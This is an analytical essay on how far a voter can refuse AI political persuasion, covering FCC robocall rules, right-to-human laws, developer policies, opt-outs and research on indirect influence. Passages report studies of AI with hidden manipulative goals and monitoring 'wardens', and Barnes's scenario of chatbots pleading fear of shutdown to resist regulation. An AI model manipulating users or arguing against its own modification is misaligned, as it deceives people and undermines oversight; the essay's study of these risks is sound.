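On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. *Political AI robocalls without consent* (Dispute Index, 2026) lists the group's proposed conditions, which already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. A caller could ring the same number no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to keep its own do-not-call list and offer an automated way to opt out.

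Club for Growth said that the current rules chill political speech and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". The National Consumer Law Center also campaigned against the request in Rouzer (2026), *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*. Critics pointed to calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms.

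The critics focused on deception, but some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, as Swenson (2026) notes in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Nothing comparable would stop an honest AI caller. If the request were granted, voters would have to opt out of honest political persuasion instead of opting in. Since the limit of three calls applies to each caller separately, a voter in a close district could get many calls before she finished opting out.

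### Consent and refusal by text

The campaign texts the voter instead of calling, so the rule on artificial voices doesn't help her. Under the TCPA, a text needs her consent only if the campaign uses an autodialer. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted that term narrowly to mean equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that works from a list of voters can therefore argue that it doesn't need consent, even if no human is involved.

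Many campaigns have a person press "send" anyway. In May 2026, Joe Shields asked the FCC to rule that a system is an autodialer if a "perfunctory human being" only clicks a button to send thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on this and on the Club for Growth request. If the FCC agreed, campaigns that text this way would need consent for the first message, though after *McLaughlin* courts could disagree with the FCC.

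Courts are also divided on whether a text is a call. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is, in a case against the Republican National Committee. But it also held that texting a video with a recorded voice isn't an artificial-voice call if the recipient has to press play, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). In July the Seventh Circuit held that texts are not "telephone calls" when people sue under the do-not-call provisions, as Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* explains. The two rulings concern different parts of the same law, so a person's rights may depend on where she lives and which part she relies on.

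Replying "stop" has also become a less reliable way to opt out. The FCC used to make callers honour any reasonable opt-out request. Since November 25, 2026, callers may choose one method, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way, as long as the call or text clearly discloses the method. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, callers may also treat a refusal of an informational message as covering only that category of message. The rule defines "informational" as containing no advertising or telemarketing, which seems to include most campaign texts. So a campaign might read the voter's "stop" as a refusal of texts about taxes and keep sending her texts about early voting. These opt-out rules may not apply to a campaign that doesn't use an autodialer.

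The FCC is considering further changes, including a way to revoke consent to all of a caller's informational messages at once. Comments were due by November 25, 2026, and replies are due by December 28.

### Asking for a human

Customer service laws let people turn down an AI without having to show that it did anything wrong. From January 1, 2027, Californians will have a right to speak to a human customer service agent. The company will have to provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The consumer advocate Elliott notes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) that other states are passing similar laws.

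In July 2026, Irish news outlets reported that EU rules would give shoppers a right to ask for a human instead of a chatbot. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* describes this as a right for shoppers generally, while the Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) describes it as a right when shopping by phone. An older, weaker EU rule requires companies to let customers contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a chatbot can be enough to meet this standard, according to *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless.

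These laws are close to the right to human-to-human interaction that Yuval Shany proposed, but they exist to help people who want something from a company, such as a refund, unlike the voter, who wants nothing from the campaign. A customer who asks for a human agent may also still face persuasion, for example to keep a subscription.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering, so it covers something like Anna's one-sided argument about abortion, provided the agenda is the assistant's own. The assistant may write a persuasive political essay if a user asks for one, but it should not produce content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate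 their political views.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, much like Breakey's sunlight test. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Claude still advised the Los Angeles voter to support Karen Bass, though she had asked whom to vote for.

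Both documents set a higher standard of respect for people's reasoning than the law does, and under either one an assistant would normally obey a user who told it not to recommend candidates. They give less protection to someone talking to a campaign's chatbot. The Model Spec ranks the instructions of the business that builds a product above those of its users, and Anthropic also generally trusts such businesses more than it trusts users. If the campaign has told its chatbot to argue for the candidate and a voter tells it to stop, the campaign's instruction normally takes priority. Anthropic sets some limits that businesses can't remove. For instance, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should not manipulate users against their own interests, but an honest argument for a candidate breaks neither rule.

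AI companies' usage policies may help keep political chatbots away from a voter who doesn't want to be persuaded by them. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibited using its services for political campaigning. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 but continued to prohibit deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. The voter can't enforce these policies herself, and a vendor that loses access to one company's model can switch to a model whose weights it can download.

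The laboratories also have safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first framework, of December 2023. It dropped the category in the April 2025 version and left persuasion to its Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's 2025 framework had no threshold for persuasion. All three companies signed a voluntary EU code of practice in 2025 that requires them to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation".

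It is a little odd that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion about a year before AI beat champion debaters at it. But even a strict framework wouldn't give anyone a way to refuse persuasion. The frameworks are meant to prevent severe, large-scale harm, and an AI that uses accurate facts and persuades willing and unwilling listeners equally may never cross their thresholds.

### Switching AI off

Some products let people avoid AI features. Since February 2026, Mozilla's Firefox browser has had a single setting that blocks its current AI features and any it adds later. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets people turn off AI-written answers, and in January 2026 it launched a separate web address where they are off by default. Apple lets iPhone owners turn off Apple Intelligence, its built-in AI tools.

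Other companies offer less. Google introduced a "Web" filter in 2024 that shows only links, but users select it after searching, and through at least 2025 no setting turned off AI summaries permanently. In 2025, Meta's WhatsApp displayed a button for its assistant that users could ignore but not remove. That April, WhatsApp added a privacy setting that stops other people in a chat from using the chat's messages with AI features. This limits what an AI can learn from a conversation, but doesn't stop a business or campaign from answering messages with a chatbot.

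All of these switches control features rather than arguments. Firefox's setting removes the browser's own AI tools but can't detect whether a language model wrote the article on the page. A searcher who turns off summaries also loses the ones about train times and tax deadlines, which she may not have objected to.

A switch of this kind makes no sense in an assistant, where AI writes everything. ChatGPT and Claude instead let people save standing instructions, so the voter can write "explain ballot measures but don't recommend how I should vote" once and expect it to apply to new chats. She can also turn off memory, which limits how much the assistant can tailor its answers to her. Standing instructions are the most precise way for her to refuse persuasion, because she can choose the topic and keep everything else. But nobody guarantees that the model will follow them every time, and she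 may not notice if it presents one side's facts more favorably.

### Advertising beside the answers

ChatGPT's ad controls are more extensive. People can turn off personalisation, dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it and delete the data OpenAI uses for ads. They can also avoid ads by giving up some messages and tools. The plans OpenAI announced in January 2026 excluded ads for users it believed were under 18 and in conversations about sensitive subjects such as politics and health. People on its more expensive subscriptions see no ads.

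Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Meta, by contrast, has used people's conversations with its assistant since December 16, 2025 to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. It said it would not use conversations about politics, religion or health to target ads. It offered no specific opt-out, so people who objected had to stop using the assistant.

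These controls apply to ads that companies identify as ads, so they wouldn't cover a hidden paid recommendation like the restaurant tip that Burtell and Woodside imagined. Consumer law in the EU and the United States generally treats such recommendations as deceptive, but it can't be enforced until someone discovers them.

### What the voter can refuse in December 2026

The voter's position depends more on how a message reaches her than on how persuasive it is.

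| What she wants to refuse | Can she? | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign's call in an AI voice to her mobile | Yes, without doing anything | The TCPA, unless the FCC creates an exemption |
| The first text from a campaign | Usually not | Consent rules apply only if the campaign uses an autodialer |
| More texts from the same campaign | Partly | The opt-out rules if they apply, or the campaign's goodwill |
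| Texts from every campaign's chatbot | No | No register exists |
| A chatbot that hides that it is an AI | In some states | Disclosure laws, which may not cover texts |
| Voting advice from her own assistant | Usually | A standing instruction, with no law behind it |
| Personalised ads in ChatGPT | Yes | A setting |
| All ads in ChatGPT | At a price | A paid plan, or fewer messages and tools |
| AI summaries in search | With some search engines | A setting, or a different search engine |

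She can always block a number, but the campaign can write to her again from another one.

A voter in Ireland would be better protected. Chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI, she could object to a party's use of her phone number for marketing, and nobody could use her data to target political ads at her without her explicit consent. But if her own assistant made a long, truthful argument for voting for one party, neither the AI Act nor data protection law would give her a right to make it stop.

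## How a refusal can fail and how it might be made to last

Even if the voter had the right she lacks today, and a single refusal bound every campaign, vendor and developer, AI could still change her mind. The refusal would cover only attempts that are aimed at her and that someone recognises as AI persuasion. She might also withdraw the refusal after having second thoughts, some of which an AI may have prompted.

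### She doesn't know an AI is involved

Users of r/changemyview had refused AI comments through the forum's rules, but the Zurich researchers posted them anyway. A refusal does little if nobody notices when a persuader ignores it.

Secrecy does reduce a persuader's influence. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wants to change many minds has to argue openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy its customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar pattern among shoppers. When a chatbot had instructions to hide that it was promoting sponsored products, 40.7% of people chose one, compared with 55.5% when the products were labelled "Sponsored" and people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them.

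The second figure also suggests that a label does little for someone already in the conversation. It could do more for someone who has refused AI persuasion, because she needs it to know that her refusal applies, not to help her resist. The label therefore has to arrive before the first argument, even if a person sent the first text.

Dishonest senders won't label their messages, so forums may also need ways to check that their members are human. AI researcher Beth Barnes suggested in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* that such certification could plausibly help. People would lose some anonymity, which matters to anyone discussing an abortion or a bad employer. A certified human could also still paste in a chatbot's text. A forum could test its checks by asking members for permission to plant AI accounts and counting how many get through.

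### Influence arrives through other people

The voter can refuse to talk to any chatbot and still be influenced by a brother-in-law who talks to one daily. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose conversations with AI move the people who accept them by 10 points, 60% of her contacts accept, and she takes on 20% of her contacts' average shift. The contacts who refuse don't move, so the average shift is 6 points, and she moves by 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 points, compared with 10 if she had accepted the conversations herself.

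The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Her shift, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| She takes on 60% of her contacts' shift | 3.6 |
| Only 1% of her contacts accept | 0.02 |
| Her contacts' own shift has faded from 10 points to 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Half of those who accept hear the opposite case | 0 |

About 1% of people reply to a campaign's chatbot, so indirect influence from campaign texts is probably tiny. A 60% acceptance rate is more realistic for an assistant that most of her friends use. The shift that remains after fading matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they recontacted listeners months later.

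Studies of human canvassers give some idea of how much of a persuasive effect people pass on to others. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) studied households with two registered voters, where canvassers urged whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. About 60% of the increase in the first person's propensity to vote passed to the other person. *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice* (2018) looked at the canvassing about transgender people that Marshall criticises, and estimated that around 90% of its effect on people's feelings reached housemates of a similar age within three weeks. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on about 100 housemates, some people may have filled in the survey for someone else, and support for an anti-discrimination law didn't spread at all. Both studies concern people who live together, so 20% isn't an unreasonable guess for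 a wider circle of friends and colleagues. Canvassers asked the people they had won over to talk to others about it, and a chatbot could easily do the same.

AI can also alter what her contacts write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users in which 60% let an AI edit every post. Because users kept influencing one another, average opinion on abortion across all users, including those who never used the AI, moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias. The example above leaves out this kind of feedback. Real people also write many posts without help, so the simulation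 suggests that small biases can add up but doesn't predict by how much.

Some influence doesn't involve an argument. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found in two randomised experiments that exposure to an AI changed how team members talked to each other and what they paid attention to. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used 1.4 million podcast episodes to trace words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", into ordinary speech. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views later paid more attention to a human partner's warmth, while users of another chatbot focused more on their partner's reasoning. A right to decline persuasion couldn't cover all of this, and probably shouldn't be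 designed to.

The voter can't forbid her brother-in-law to repeat what he has heard, but a law could limit how fast and how much persuasive chatbots write to everyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its persuasive effect fell by roughly 30%, which would reduce her 1.2 points to about 0.8. Such limits would do little harm if they applied only to campaigns' chatbots, but much more if they applied to assistants, which people also use to draft contracts and explain diagnoses.

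AI-free places are another option. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) describes people who already hold phone-free gatherings, and a school or discussion group could make a similar rule for AI. But members would still bring opinions they had formed with an AI's help. Researchers could use Nickerson's method to measure how much either remedy achieves, by giving one member of a household a chatbot, with or without the limits, and surveying the other.

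### A service she needs has AI built in

A 2023 article in The Conversation proposed a right to "AI-free sanctuaries". People could opt out of AI in sensitive areas of life for as long as they chose, with no economic or social penalty, and a human would make the final decision about them. The promise of no penalty is hard to keep. Kane argues that the usual options, switching off a setting or giving up the service, are false choices. Someone can turn off location tracking in a social media app but still need tracking to order a ride, and giving up her smartphone may cut her off from her community.

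Search is probably where this matters most for persuasion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary of a disputed issue moved closer to the summary's position than people who saw none, and summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle. Avoiding AI may also put people at a growing disadvantage. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that trusting a very capable AI will usually be in people's own interest, so its persuasion won't feel like a sales pitch, and people will have good reasons to believe the AI and few reasons to check what it says.

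Refusal by topic would let her keep the service, because her assistant could stop arguing about abortion but still help with pension forms. However, a cautious developer might apply the refusal strictly and withhold plain facts about abortion too. A tester could ask an assistant the same hundred questions with and without the refusal, count the factual answers that disappear, and check whether readers' opinions move any less.

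Lawmakers could go further and require an equivalent service without AI at the same price. If that means employing people, the service would cost more to provide, and some companies would withdraw it instead, as Google and Meta did with political ads in the EU. Compliance would at least be easy to check. Mystery shoppers could make identical requests, with half of the shoppers refusing AI, and compare the prices, waiting times and mistakes.

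### The system argues her out of refusing

An assistant that still helps her with recipes could mention, perhaps correctly, that she is missing something by refusing political advice. Barnes imagined companies that faced unwelcome regulation going further and having companion chatbots tell users they were afraid of being modified or shut down. Some companion apps already do something like this on a small scale when they try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

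Chatbots might come to argue on their own behalf without anyone planning it. A reader of Barnes's essay prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for an opinion on a bill to stop chatbots persuading people. In five attempts, by the reader's count, its answers supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and were confused once. The test was tiny and the model is obsolete, but the reader reasonably worried that training may encourage chatbots to argue this way if users reward them for it.

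A binding refusal would help here, like the bans that some casinos let gamblers place on themselves. The voter's refusal would take effect at once, but a request to lift it would take effect only after a waiting period. The switch should also be outside the conversation, on a settings page that the chatbot can't open or bring up.

It is hard to decide how long the wait should be. A day would stop her from deciding in the middle of a chat, but the persuasion would not wear off by then, since more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A month's wait would outlast most of the effect, but it would also prevent a voter who first heard of a ballot measure in mid-October from getting an AI's advice on it before the election.

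Any wait before she can reverse her refusal lets her earlier self overrule her later self, who may have learned something. Kane points out that research participants can usually withdraw their consent at any time. That principle doesn't rule out binding refusals, because it requires that people be able to leave immediately but doesn't specify how quickly they must be able to return.

Testing this on people who have really refused would be unethical, but volunteers could agree to a trial. They would refuse persuasion on a minor topic, and a chatbot would later try to talk them out of it. Researchers could have them wait no time, a day or a week before lifting the refusal, count how many went through with it, and ask those people a month later whether they were glad they had.

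### The requests keep coming until she agrees

A company can overcome a user's refusal by asking again, even if it never changes her mind. Suppose she has a 5% chance of agreeing each time a prompt appears, because she is tired or taps the wrong button. After 20 prompts, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company will usually get her agreement if it asks again a week after each refusal but treats any agreement as lasting until she finds the menu to withdraw it.

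Barnes also argues that a persuader doesn't have to convince anyone permanently in one conversation. It is enough that people come to trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off. Accidentally agreeing to persuasion once could start that cycle.

The obvious remedy is to assume refusal unless a person opts in, and to bar repeat requests for a fixed period. EU law already restricts repeat requests for political targeting after an automated refusal. But experience with consent pop-ups shows that companies can undermine a default if they design the screen. Campaigns would also have to check a shared register, because otherwise each could still ask once.

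Even if companies obeyed a refusal by default, people who would have welcomed the arguments but never look at their settings wouldn't hear them. New candidates with few volunteers would suffer most. The default seems reasonable for uninvited messages, where the sender has chosen the listener, but excessive for an assistant, since someone who asks one whom to vote for has already chosen to hear its view.

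Companies hold the data that would show whether repetition wears people down. They could compare people who agreed at the first prompt with people who agreed at the tenth, and ask both groups a week later whether they remembered agreeing and still agreed. If most of the second group wanted to withdraw, the extra prompts had made them comply without consenting.

### The filter becomes a persuader

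The voter could also have an AI that reads incoming messages and warns her about some of them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people. Each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which strategy to pitch to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time when people dealt with it alone, but 30.4% of the time when a second AI, the "warden", watched the chat and advised them privately.

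The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the first AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the sensible choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes flagged sound advice about average returns as possible manipulation. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, then on these figures a warden is worth having when more than about one conversation in five is with a manipulator. Manipulators may well send that share of messages from strangers, but the share is presumably lower for messages from a doctor's surgery.

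The warden was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. In simulations where AI models also played the users, weak wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the manipulators cut it to 10.8%. So the voter might not need an AI as good as the campaign's. But these wardens were looking for manipulation, which an honest campaign chatbot doesn't use. To enforce her refusal, a filter would have to recognise any message that argues for something, even if it argues fairly.

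When a warning arrives also matters. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 150 participants a browser tool that flagged manipulative replies as they appeared. Simple warnings reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly help, and neither did making them write a response to each warning. Across the experiment, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative reply themselves, so the warnings seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. They might work less well after a few months, since people get used to repeated warnings.

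A filter that decides what she reads has great influence over her, and whoever writes its instructions can abuse that influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that has Grok, xAI's model, explain other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. When they removed one instruction, which told Grok among other things to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

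Even a well-meant filter can shift opinions if it summarises messages. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, which are now old, changed the framing of around 15% of the texts they summarised, and one small model changed 34.5%. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews in different orders. Whichever came first anchored people's judgment, and only the reviews could dislodge an earlier impression. People often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. A filter should therefore withhold or flag a message without changing its wording.

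It would also help if the filter ran on her own device, since it has to read her private conversations, and if it came from someone with no stake in her opinions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights partly to protect privacy. Anyone could then test the filter by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in which side they support and comparing what it lets through.

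Barnes thinks such filters have to come early because, once very persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could take over any attempt to certify which AIs are truthful. AI already out-argues champion debaters in experiments, so there may be little time left. But the effects of a single chat mostly fade and few people answer strangers' chatbots, so it is probably not too late.

### Thinking in private while others compete

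In 2021, Paul Christiano made a more ambitious proposal, which was to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever views spread best and whatever AI is available first. In his example, Alice and Bob let AI systems compete on their behalf and keep them safe, while they think and talk at their own pace. Their conclusions then don't depend on who is winning. The voter's refusal is a modest version of this, since the campaign continues but can't reach her while she makes up her mind.

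Christiano admitted that persuasion is hard to classify. People need to hear good arguments from those who believe them, and they can't resolve a disagreement without talking. But talking also lets Alice leave things out or play on Bob's fears. Christiano had no clean solution. Alice and Bob could agree on rules against manipulation, or they could think separately, possibly for a very long time. But then they would stop learning from each other, and one of them might become hostile before they meet again.

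He also worried about losing the discipline that competition provides. A community with terrible habits of reasoning normally loses ground to others with more accurate beliefs. If it is insulated from outside pressure, it may stay wrong indefinitely. The same applies to individuals. Someone who refuses every argument about her investments will still notice if she loses money, but she gets no comparable correction to her opinion of a foreign war.

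Wei Dai, whose earlier writing had inspired much of Christiano's discussion of persuasion, worried in reply that if persuasion becomes powerful enough, Alice can't tell whether Bob or the AI he has delegated to is reasoning in good faith or trying to manipulate her. Small groups whose members trust one another could still think together, but they couldn't pass on what they learned, because outsiders wouldn't dare to listen.

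Barnes describes how this could divide a society. People who fear manipulation by other groups' AI have a reason to limit themselves and their children to material that fits their own ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into isolated communities that can hardly cooperate. Barnes thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that seek power for themselves, and noted that earlier alarms about declining public reasoning have often been wrong.

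Isolation may not even keep out AI's influence. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral language model moved opinions more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, possibly because members of mixed groups already hear other views from each other. A community that shuts out its opponents but lets in one assistant might therefore be unusually easy for that assistant to sway. Though only a simulation, this suggests that a refusal does least harm when it covers both sides' AI and leaves the voter free to argue with her neighbours.

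### Judging the influence instead of refusing it

Society could instead let assistants influence people and check whether the influence is good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls as its standard, because participants read balanced briefing materials, question competing experts and talk to each other. The researchers assume this is a fair way to change minds, so people can accept it as a standard without agreeing on the right answers.

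After people discussed the policies with the AI models, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as opinions had in the polls. The opinions of people who chatted about travel instead did not follow this pattern. About 44% of those who discussed the policies said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, although users liked some much more than others.

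The match wasn't complete, because the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, while the AI conversations didn't narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the models told people what they wanted to hear. They also acknowledge that somebody has to choose a poll's briefing materials, that poll results go out of date, and that an AI could sometimes do better than a poll.

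A regulator could use this method to watch for a model that moves people in an odd direction, particularly one that benefits its developer. It would be less useful against a campaign's chatbot, which everyone already knows is one-sided. It also doesn't give anyone a way to refuse persuasion. The voter may object to an assistant influencing her vote even if, on average, it moves people as a good discussion would. The benchmark could still help her decide which assistants to exempt from her refusal, so it may work better alongside a right of refusal than in place of one.

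### What refusing costs

A refusal that covered every AI message would block some that she needs, such as a flood alert or a bank's warning about fraud. These warnings need an exemption, but if it covered any message presented as a warning, campaigns would soon send "warnings" about their opponents. An exemption for a narrow list of senders, such as emergency services and her own bank, would be harder to abuse than one based on what the message is about.

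She might also end up with a more slanted view of the news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American outlets across the left, centre and right. The summaries were broadly accurate and had less political bias and negative emotion than the articles. If she turns them off, she gets her newspaper's slant, but she also gets the full article, which may matter more to her.

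The greatest disadvantage of refusing may come from other people's choices. In the quiz experiment, people did much better when Claude argued for the right answer than those working alone. If her colleagues get honest advice of that quality on salaries, benefits and contracts, and she refuses it, she will tend to do worse than they do. The gap will widen as the advice improves, and it will be hardest on people who can't afford a human adviser. Falling behind in this way could lead more people to give up their refusal than any chatbot's arguments would.

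These costs fall mainly on people who refuse AI altogether. If the voter refuses only uninvited political persuasion, she keeps the bank's warnings, the news summaries and the salary advice. She loses some campaign texts and perhaps an argument that would have changed her mind.
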